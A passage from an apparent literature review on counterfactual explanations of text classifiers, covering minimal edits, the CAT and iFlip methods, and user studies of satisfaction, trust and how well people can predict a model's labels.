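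The right measure of minimality also depends on the explanation's purpose. For guidance, they suggest measuring the real effort a change would take. To test for bias, the measure can penalise changes to everything except the sensitive features. To find vulnerabilities, it should favour tiny changes, even meaningless ones. They support these proposals with examples and report no experiment.

Two small studies outside text classification suggest that purpose and personal circumstances affect what people want from an explanation. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 crowdworkers preferred, only 64% of the time, the counterfactual that a proximity measure would select. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) found that the choice between causal and counterfactual explanations in smart environments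 depended on context. The causal explanations had simpler wording, while the counterfactuals offered a solution.

White and d'Avila Garcez's objection has little force when the user wants guidance. If a moderation filter blocks someone's post, that person needs one acceptable rewording that gets through, and a valid edit provides it even if it reveals nothing about other posts. The objection is much stronger when a developer wants to understand the filter, because the developer has to know what it will do with posts that nobody has written yet. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues say that presenting many counterfactuals is very important for that purpose.

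## Which edits people accept as explanations

When a moderation filter blocks a post, the person who wrote it can test a suggested rewording by posting it. But someone who wants to know why the filter blocked the post has to judge whether the rewording gives a reason, and may decide it doesn't, even if the edit is valid and as small as possible.

### Four grounds for rejecting a valid edit

An edit can stop just past the decision boundary, where the text still reads like the original class. Changing "superb" to "good" in the invented film review leaves mild praise. In the CEval example from Nguyen and colleagues, changing "feels long" to "feels a bit long" still leaves a mild complaint. The evidence for this objection is indirect, since it comes from edits that people write themselves, which usually go well past the boundary.

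An edit can also change a prediction without showing a reason for it. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, describe a news classifier that assigns the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" to Sci/Tech. Replacing the single word "technologies" with "jobs" changes the label to Business, and so does replacing "time" with "investment". Chemmengath and colleagues find the "investment" edit less intuitive, because the headline already mentioned money and is still about technologies. This is their own judgement, as their user studies tested a remedy for the problem, not this pair of edits.

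Broken text is a more obvious failing. The method GYC (Generate Your Counterfactuals) changed "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" to "Movie Studios to sue juveniles psychiatrically" to turn it into business news. The edited headline is unintelligible, so readers can't tell why it would belong in the business section. Studies with readers support this objection better than the others. For example, people who rated edited central bank sentences gave the lowest fluency scores to the method that left sentences unfinished, but they weren't asked whether the edits explained anything.

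Finally, readers may understand an edit and still not accept the changed text as a good reason for the prediction. When MiCE changes a film rating from 7/10 to 4/10, for example, a reader can believe that the classifier relies on the rating and still object that one number is no reason to call an enthusiastic review negative. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found a related pattern in explanations of decisions about people, where every explanation with a low fairness rating also had a low satisfaction rating. For edited text, the support for this objection comes from examples like the film rating.

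### Correcting a misread digit

In most user studies, people judge explanations that a program has written. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, instead asked people to create their own. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and took 50 of the 107 test images that it mislabeled. For each image, 42 computer science students were told the wrong label and the right one, for example that the classifier had labeled a 5 as a 3. They then added or erased pixels to help the classifier label the image correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. In a second study, a pilot, just five participants corrected 30 doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

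Delaney and colleagues gave the same images to four programs. Min-Edit uses the optimisation method of Wachter and colleagues. The other three, CEM-PN, VLK and Revise, add a component meant to keep the edited image realistic.

On the digits, Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK all changed the images significantly less than people did. Revise's edits were larger than the human ones by the sum of absolute pixel changes, but not reliably different by straight-line distance. Students told to edit minimally made smaller changes than the other students, but their edits were still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK.

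The human edits were also farther from the decision boundary. To measure this, Delaney and colleagues ran the classifier many times with random neurons switched off and averaged its confidence. For the digits, the average was 0.94 for human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs' edits. For the doodles, it was 0.71 for human edits and at most 0.34 for the programs' edits.

When the classifier mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades. When it mistook an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, they added the missing features. People added pixels more often than they erased them, whereas the programs tended to make small changes that a viewer would hardly notice. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical member of the right class rather than the nearest image with the right label, and propose in the abstract of the journal version that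 the difference between people and programs comes from "explanation goals".

As Delaney and colleagues describe it, an earlier study by Cai and colleagues had a broadly similar result. In that study, 1,150 people drew common objects for a program to recognise. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, showing other people's drawings of the intended object improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the system and what it could do, but showing similar drawings of different objects did not.

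The task that Delaney and colleagues set may have encouraged large edits. The students couldn't run the classifier, so they couldn't tell when they had crossed the boundary, and drawing an unmistakable 5 was the safe choice. The instructions also asked them to help the program, which is different from explaining its mistake to somebody. Language models that edit an input without checking the result also go far past the boundary unless asked for a minimal edit. The size of the students' edits may therefore reflect caution more than their view of what makes a good explanation.

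Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the human edits of an image before comparing them with a program's edit. Averaging may have made the human edits look more typical of their class, since one person's odd stroke fades when 41 other drawings lack it. It can't explain why the human edits were larger, because the average image is never farther from the original than the individual edits are on average.

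There are two reasons to be careful about applying these results to text. First, the students turned an unclear 5 into a better 5, so the gold label stayed the same and a larger edit did no harm. An edit that turns a favourable film review into a hostile one changes the gold label and contradicts what the reviewer wrote, and each further change leaves less of the original. Second, a single word can mean a great deal, unlike a single pixel, so an edit to text can be both meaningful and small. Replacing "superb" with "awful" changes only one word, whereas adding rotor blades to an image changes many pixels.

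### How people edit film reviews

People change few words when they edit film reviews. On the 488 reviews in the CEval benchmark, the average word distance was 0.16 for crowdworkers and 0.14 for experts. For the four programs that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it ranged from 0.20 for MiCE to 0.33 for CREST.

However, both groups of people were trying to keep their edits small. The crowdworkers' versions come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), a project with 713 workers. According to *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Kaushik and colleagues asked for minimal revisions that would reverse the sentiment and keep the text coherent. *CORE* (2022) describes its own instructions as similar, and they forbid adding or removing any extra information. Kaushik and colleagues also screened the revisions, and approved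 none of them for 60 reviews.

The experts' edits come from Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To test whether models place the boundary between labels correctly, they had experts make small but meaningful changes that alter the gold label. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with these expert edits, not the crowdworkers', and found that the human edits were slightly smaller.

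The film reviews therefore show that people can reverse a text's meaning with few changes when they try to, but not that they would choose a small edit without being asked for one.

The human edits changed few words but went past the classifier's decision boundary. In one review from CEval, the writer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash" and adds that it still has him "screwed up" 17 years later. An expert changed these phrases to "incredible", "pure gold" and "pumped up". MiCE changed only "terrible" and "trash", and that was enough to make the BERT classifier 99.9% confident that the review was positive. Changing "screwed up" was probably unnecessary for the classifier, but without that change the reviewer seems to both praise the film and complain about it.

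The averages suggest the same. The experts' edits flipped 84% of the classifier's predictions and raised the probability of the contrast label by an average of 0.83, including the edits that failed. The successful edits must therefore have raised it by about 0.9 or more. People seem to make edits like "awful" in the invented example, rather than "good". This agrees with what Delaney and colleagues found for images, and the explanation is similar. The editors were trying to reverse the meaning for human readers and had no access to the classifier.

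"Minimality" can mean two separate things, changing few words or changing the text only enough to cross the decision boundary. People who write edits can keep the number of changed words low when asked, but they have no reason to choose the weakest word that would change the prediction.

### One change or several

The edits people write may differ from the ones they like to read. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 100 methods and found that researchers had compared only seven with another method in a user study. Most researchers agree that a good explanation should change few features, but Keane and colleagues found little evidence about how few. Some papers recommended one or two, while others allowed 8 to 30.

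Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests they know of, varying the typical number of features that differed between the original and the counterfactual. Participants rated explanations with two or three differences much better than those with one. Earlier studies that found counterfactuals useful had shown people only single changes, so they could not have revealed this preference.

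One possible reason is that a counterfactual that changes only one factor might strike people as shallow. Domnich and colleagues infer this from experiments by Zemla and colleagues on everyday explanations, in which people preferred accounts that combined several causes to accounts that named only one, even when the added causes were not true. If this inference is right, readers may find an explanation more satisfying because it includes changes that had no effect on the prediction.

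The preference for two or three differences doesn't translate easily into a number of words. In a table about a loan applicant, each feature, such as income or age, has its own meaning, so changing one feature changes one factor. In text, changing two words may change only one factor, as in the "awful" edit, and changing one word, such as MiCE's "house" for "town", may change none. Keane and colleagues expect the best number to differ between tables, text and images, especially because people group several items into one unit.

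A more sensible way to apply the result from tables to text would be to count the reasons an edit provides. "The film is dull but the acting is great" changes two words, making the criticism of the film stronger and the praise for the acting weaker. The invented classifier gives it the same total as the edit that only changes "superb" to "good". If the result carries over, readers may prefer the version with two changes.

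Keane and colleagues also object to the assumption that a closer counterfactual is more plausible. They know of no study in which people's ratings confirm it. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms but makes no sense. The few comparisons of methods have mixed results. According to Delaney and colleagues, Förster and colleagues found that people rated the counterfactuals from their own method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. Kuhl and colleagues compared methods that favoured inputs resembling the training data with methods that did not, and found no evidence that people could tell the methods apart.

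### Feasibility and trust

Domnich and colleagues studied which qualities make people satisfied with a counterfactual explanation. They recruited 206 participants and excluded 10 for reasons such as failing attention checks. Each participant rated 30 explanations, based mostly on the output of real programs for tables of data about income or diabetes. The researchers altered some explanations so that the set would include both good and bad examples. One explanation concerns a 31-year-old woman who has a high-school education, works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According to the explanation, she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

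Participants rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Feasibility meant that the suggested changes were realistic and that a person could carry them out. Trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the promised result. Participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex) and everything else from 1 to 6.

Domnich and colleagues then fitted a linear equation that predicts satisfaction from the other ratings. Each coefficient in the table is the expected change in satisfaction when that rating rises by one point and the others stay the same. The last column comes from a second equation that leaves out feasibility and trust.

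| Quality | All seven qualities | Without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The full equation accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the shorter one for 58%. Feasibility and trust were the best predictors, followed by completeness. The coefficient for complexity was small but positive, so participants did not rate explanations as less satisfying for containing more detail.

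These figures do not show that making an explanation more feasible would satisfy people more. The same person gave all eight ratings of an explanation, and someone who likes it may rate it higher on everything. A single underlying factor accounted for about 40% of the variation in the seven qualities, and feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all contributed strongly to it. The tiny coefficient for fairness is therefore probably misleading, as the other ratings may hide the effect of unfairness.

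Groups of participants with different rating habits also differed in medical background and machine learning experience, but not significantly in age or education. An average over all participants may therefore describe neither doctors nor programmers well.

For text, how much feasibility matters depends on who reads the explanation. It matters to the person whose post was blocked, who needs a rewording that keeps their meaning. It hardly makes sense for a published film review, because nobody will revise the review to get another label. The closest equivalent for a review is perhaps plausibility.

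Trust is easier to apply to text classifiers. Participants had to guess whether a bachelor's degree would raise the woman's income, but a text classifier can be run on the edited sentence. A valid edit changes the label by definition, so it deserves trust in this narrow sense. But readers who see only the edited text don't know that the edit is valid, and may doubt that "good" makes the classifier label the review negative. Showing them the new label would remove that doubt, but they might still feel that the label is wrong.

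### Naming the topic that changed

Chemmengath and colleagues did test explanations of text classifiers on readers. Their method, CAT (Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text), is a response to edits like "investment" that change the label without naming a reason. It works as follows:

1. CAT finds the words that most influence the prediction and masks them, or inserts a mask next to them. BERT suggests words for the gaps.
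2. A set of 42 topic classifiers scores each candidate text for subjects such as medicine, politics or cryptography. They come from two other collections of texts, so the news classifier's own training data need not contain these topics.
3. CAT keeps the candidates with the best overall score and uses them for another round of changes if it needs one.

The score it maximises is

largest change in any topic score − β · (number of topics that change by more than τ) + λ · (preference for a new label) + η · (likelihood of the text) − ν · (word distance).

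The first two terms favour an edit that clearly changes one topic and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining terms correspond to validity, fluency and minimality, and β, λ, η and ν set the relative weights. CAT shows the user the edited text and a list of topics the edit added or removed. For the headline "Kazaa Owner Cheers File-Swapping Decision", it replaces "File" with "Salary", which changes the label from Sci/Tech to Sports. The added topics include baseball and hockey, and the removed topics include cryptography.

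Two studies compared CAT with other methods, using 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. In the first study, 37 volunteers saw explanations from CAT, from a version of CAT without topics, and from GYC. In the second, the other 38 saw explanations from the two versions of CAT and from MiCE with and without its special training. Each participant read seven headlines per method in the first study and five in the second, without knowing which method had produced the explanations.

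For each headline, participants used the explanation to work out which of the four labels the classifier had given the original, or answered "Can't tell". They also rated each method from 1 to 5 for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability.

Participants identified the label significantly more often with CAT than with GYC. CAT also beat MiCE, which did much better than GYC. Participants rated CAT highest on all four qualities, and its best score was for understandability. The version of CAT without topics also beat GYC at the labelling task, so topics don't fully explain CAT's advantage over GYC. But this version was rated clearly lower than the full one, which suggests that readers liked having a topic named. One participant called "the additional info" useful.

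This is the best evidence here for the objection that a word swap alone doesn't give a reason. It is weaker evidence that CAT gives the right reason, because the topic classifiers are separate models that describe how the edit changed the text. The classifier being explained may not use those topics.

An example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, illustrates the risk. One sentence describes two outdoor workers talking "while on break", and the other says there are people on the sidewalk. CAT replaces "break" with "lawn", and the classifier then labels the pair a contradiction. CAT lists electronics as the topic that disappeared. Chemmengath and colleagues say that "break" is often associated with electronics and that knowing this can make the prediction clearer. But "break" here means a rest, and neither version of the sentence is about electronics. A reader could rate such an explanation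 as more complete because of a topic that played no part in the prediction.

The methods also differed in how much of the text they changed. On news headlines, CAT's average word distance was 0.19, compared with 0.42 for MiCE on the same classifier. On a simpler classifier, CAT's was 0.22 and GYC's was 0.40. Participants may have preferred CAT partly because its edits were smaller, just as the lay raters of central bank sentences seem to have preferred smaller edits. This need not contradict the preference for two or three changes in tables, since a distance of 0.19 in a ten-word headline is about two words.

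Chemmengath and colleagues chose news headlines because they were the only texts on which CAT had done worse than a competitor on an automatic measure. The measure estimates fluency by comparing GPT-2's losses on the edited and original headlines, with 1 as the ideal. MiCE scored 1.01, about as fluent as the originals, and CAT scored 0.90. Readers still preferred CAT, so a small disadvantage on this measure mattered little to them.

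### Three raters and ten news articles

The user study of iFlip, which lets a language model retry failed edits, is more recent but much smaller. Wang, Wang and Feldhus had three people rate edits of 10 news articles made by iFlip, FIZLE, and CGG, which identifies important words for the language model. The iFlip version in the study used the language model's own written criticism as feedback.

Participants rated edits from 1 to 6 on three qualities. Completeness meant that the edit sufficiently explained the classifier's decision. Satisfaction meant that it effectively showed how to reach a different outcome. Feasibility meant that the changes were practical, realistic and actionable.

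| | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 |
| Satisfaction | 2.67 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Feasibility | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.83 |

The differences are large, and the raters mostly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for completeness and 0.87 for the other two qualities. Three language models rated the same qualities and also put iFlip first, but with a smaller lead. Their average satisfaction scores were 4.47 for iFlip and about 3.1 for each of the other methods. Wang, Wang and Feldhus present the study only as a complement to their automatic measures and list its size as a limitation.

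Many of the edits from CGG and FIZLE were invalid, which is a bigger problem than the number of raters. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that the failed edits often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organisation, which left the prediction unchanged. In their automatic tests on news articles, FIZLE flipped 16% to 42% of predictions, CGG 36% to 53%, and this version of iFlip 73% to 90%, depending on the language model. An edit that leaves the label unchanged can't show how to reach a different outcome, so it deserves a low satisfaction score by definition. The baselines' ratings varied widely, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 2.0 on a six-point scale, which would fit a mixture of edits that worked and edits that didn't.

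Wang, Wang and Feldhus also noticed changes that didn't fit the context and made the text unnatural. This supports the objection to broken text, although the ratings don't separate the effect of broken text from that of failed flips. The feasibility scores are also hard to interpret because a news article reports something that has happened, and it is unclear what it would mean for a reader to act on a version in which something else happened.

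The study is good evidence that readers prefer edits that change the classifier's prediction to edits that don't. To find out whether they prefer "good" or "awful", researchers would have to show them only valid edits of the same text, and separately vary how many words each edit changes and how far it moves the text past the decision boundary.

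## Whether satisfying edits help people predict the model

Readers who find an edit satisfying may also feel that they understand the classifier, but their ratings can't show whether they do. A better test is to have people use what they learned, for example by predicting which label the classifier will give a text they haven't seen.

### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand a zip or a toilet, and lower their estimate after trying to explain the mechanism step by step. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) worry that explanations of AI systems could similarly make people feel better about a system and trust it more without teaching them how it works. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues more generally that the sense of understanding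 is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, because overconfidence and hindsight can also produce that sense.

Ease of reading may add to the feeling. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to take in, for instance because they have met it before or because the print is clear. They call this ease processing fluency. It describes the reader's experience, whereas the fluency condition describes the text. "The film is slow but the acting is fine" is a fluent sentence however it is printed, but it is harder to process in pale grey letters. People presumably read grammatical sentences more easily than broken ones, so a fluent edit might seem more convincing without being more informative. Testing this conjecture would require edits that carry the same information but differ in how easily people read them.

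An explanation can make people feel that they understand a system better without helping them predict it. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants who received contrastive rules said they understood the app better than those who received no explanation. The rules helped them identify the decisive feature but not predict the app's advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

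### Predicting the next output

Researchers measure simulatability in two main ways, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input with an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, the model's output and the explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. "Counterfactual" here describes the test question, and the explanation can be of any kind, such as a highlight or a paragraph of reasoning.

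The usual score is a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The second term matters because people can often guess a classifier's label by reading the text. Suppose a reader knows that the invented classifier labels the original film review positive, and has to predict its labels for four new texts. At first, the reader bases these predictions on the ordinary meaning of each text. Then the reader learns that changing "superb" to "fine" makes the classifier label the review negative, and concludes that it requires strong praise for a positive label.

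| New text | Classifier's label | Guess without the edit | Guess with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is slow but the acting is great | positive (+0.4) | positive | positive |
| The film is slow but the acting is good | negative (−0.2) | positive | negative |
| The movie is slow but the acting is superb | negative (−0.1) | positive | positive |
| The acting is good | positive (+0.9) | positive | negative |

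The reader gets two of the four right both times, so the gain is 0. After seeing the edit, the reader corrects one wrong guess but changes a right guess to a wrong one by applying the conclusion to a review that doesn't contain "slow". Such a test can't include the edited text, because the explanation already gives its label.

People who can predict a model's output can still miss its mistakes. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) cites a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of a transparent model with few features, but were less able to notice when that model had made a mistake.

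### Feeding aliens

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports the experiment that bears most directly on minimality, a comparison of two kinds of counterfactual. Participants played zookeepers who had to work out what to feed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, they chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed the pack, from zero to six, and a model calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. The pack started with 10 aliens, and the best players earned a bonus.

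The pack's growth depended on the number of plant 2 leaves only if the player also chose one or two plant 4 leaves, or at least four plant 5 leaves. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. Kuhl and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, on data that followed this pattern. After every second round, players saw their last two choices and, for each, a combination that would have given a better result.

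One group saw the closest such combination, while the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to occur in the model's training data and so could be farther from the player's choice. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible combinations to teach people more about the data.

They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for reasons such as failing attention checks or repeating the same choice without success, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Contrary to their expectations, the closest group ended with larger packs. The difference was statistically significant in the last two rounds but not when averaged over the whole game. Each round multiplies the previous pack size, so a small early advantage could have grown into the final difference.

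The closest group was no better at explaining its success. When asked which plants mattered, its members were right about 2.85 of the five on average, compared with 3.21 in the plausible group and 2.5 expected from random answers. The two groups did not differ significantly, but only the plausible group did reliably better than chance on this question. Both groups beat chance when asked which plants did not matter, averaging 3.13 and 3.18.

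The two groups also gave similar ratings. The closest group gave the feedback an average of 3.70 for helping them to increase the pack, and the plausible group gave it 3.64. For whether it would help other people, the averages were 3.75 and 3.65. Ratings alone would not have shown the difference in performance. In the companion study, people who received counterfactuals performed better and gave higher ratings than people who received no explanation. Ratings may be more useful for telling whether people received an explanation than for telling which explanation was more useful.

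Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the closest group's advantage. People may find a possibility more plausible when it resembles what happened. A near miss may motivate them, and a larger change may be harder to take in. Kuhl and colleagues also warn that the effect is small and that nobody has validated their questionnaire on a large scale.

Pack size only partly measures understanding, because a player can copy the better combination given in the feedback in the next round. Someone who did this would do well without being able to say which plants matter, and the closest group behaved roughly this way.

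The comparison resembles the conflict between small edits and natural ones, but the results may not carry over to text. Beginners at the game don't know what aliens normally eat, so every diet seems equally plausible to them. An unnatural film review could confuse readers because they know what reviews normally look like. The game's plausibility rule was also stricter than the fluency condition, which doesn't require an edited sentence to appear in the training data.

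### Over the limit

Warren and colleagues came closer to measuring simulatability. They invented an app, SafeLimit, that classifies whether a person has drunk too much to drive, using units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the stomach is full. In training, participants predicted the app's output for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. In testing, they predicted its output for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations.

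During training, the three groups received different texts with the right answers. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. The causal group would read that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. The table shows accuracy over both phases and the summed ratings for satisfaction and trust.

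| Group | Participants | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the people were over the limit, so guessing at random would give 50% accuracy. The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than four of the 80 predictions. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either other group's.

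The difference between the two kinds of explanation appears much larger in the ratings. Participants were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted them significantly more. The control group also gave higher average ratings than the causal group, but not significantly higher. Yet people shown counterfactuals were not measurably better at predicting the app than people shown causal explanations. A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports this experiment and two others, with 136 and 211 participants. It concludes that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations and that users prefer them.

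The counterfactual group received more information, because each counterfactual also gave the verdict for a second, slightly different person. Their 40 explanations therefore amounted to 80 cases with known answers. The causal explanations named a feature but added no new case, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this may be why people were dissatisfied with those explanations. A valid text edit likewise gives people a second text and its label.

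Participants did better on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, than on weight, drinking time and units. They also improved on gender and stomach fullness between the phases, whichever explanation they had received. Warren and colleagues found signs that the number of different values matters more than whether a feature is a category or a quantity. Accuracy was lowest for drinking time, which had 60 values in the materials, and weight, which had 36. Words are categories, but a single position in a sentence can hold any of thousands of them, so by this account a text classifier should be very hard to predict.

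### Rewriting hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers trained to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants predicted the classifiers' output on new reviews and edited reviews to lower the probability of the original label. They saw explanations during their own training but not during the test.

The explanations were highlights and word weights, not counterfactuals. For a linear classifier, participants who had seen the weights lowered its confidence more than those who had received no explanation. For a BERT classifier, common methods that highlight the important words in one review at a time did not help. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and studying a list of its weights did help people manipulate BERT effectively.

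The useful explanation was global, covering the classifier's behaviour on reviews in general. This fits Woodward's requirement that an explanation include a generalisation. Likewise, a reader could learn to watch out for "movie" from a list of the invented classifier's weights, but not from highlights on the original film review.

A minimal edit is also local, so it might fail for the same reason as the highlights. But it shows how the prediction changes when a word from outside the review is added. We can't tell from Arora and colleagues' results whether that is enough. Their editing task is also easier than prediction in one respect, because a person who knows a few words that reliably lower the classifier's confidence can succeed without knowing how it treats other words.

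### Guessing a robot's answers

In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers tried to predict how GPT-4, which was described to them as a "robot", would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. They were told to predict its answer, not give their own. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the altered question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's own explanation, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards.

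Hong and Roth altered 50 questions in seven ways. Three language models wrote some of the new versions. The other versions replaced a key term with a related one, changed a quantifier such as "all" to "some", added background facts, or reversed an assumption.

| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
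| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could well be due to chance, but participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations appeared only in the second phase. On questions with a reversed assumption, participants did worse than random guessing even with the explanation.

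The participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. An explanation helped when it included a criterion that also applied to the new question. One participant used an explanation about a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils to predict the answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. When the altered question was almost the same as the original, people could guess the answer without an explanation. Some explanations misled participants because they were "persuasive but not diagnostic". One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous.

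Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the explanations seemed far more useful in this test, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judging model and 15 for a stronger one. But the judging model agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of the yes-or-no predictions, so it is a poor substitute for them.

That limits what their later paper can show about people, since language models made all its predictions, but the paper does test fluency. Hong and Roth identified the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer and presented them as explanations in different ways. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as a smoother sentence,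 the gain was only about 2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that simulatability depends more on the information than on the wording. The rewriting may have removed some information, so the result doesn't show that fluency does harm.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, between 18 and 24 points. However, much of this benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by 18 on average for the answers of two other models. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question rather than about Llama. Similarly, an edit that merely draws attention to the praise in a review could help people predict any competent sentiment classifier.

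None of these self-explanations were counterfactuals. An invalid self-generated counterfactual could mislead people in a more basic way, because they would start with a wrong belief about how the model labels the edited text. When Mayne and colleagues tested the models' minimal edits, most were invalid.

### A test for edited sentences

The CAT study by Chemmengath and colleagues comes closest to a simulation test of edited text. But its participants had to identify the label of the headline being explained, so the study can't show whether they could have predicted the label of a new headline.

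A suitable experiment could have people learn from explained examples and then predict labels for new texts without help, as in the SafeLimit study. As in the alien game, the groups would receive different kinds of valid counterfactuals, for example small edits such as "good" and larger ones such as "awful". A control group would see the original texts with their labels, plus an equal number of unrelated labelled texts, so that every group had the same number of examples to learn from.

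The choice of new texts would matter most. If a classifier labels 98% of ordinary film reviews correctly, people can predict its labels almost perfectly just by reading the reviews, so edits can't help much. The test should therefore use texts that the classifier labels differently from a competent reader. For example, MiCE's edit of a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 should help people predict the label of an enthusiastic review that ends in 3/10, because most people would otherwise expect the classifier to label it positive. Participants should also state how confident they are in each prediction, because an edit they like may still do harm by making them more confident in wrong answers.
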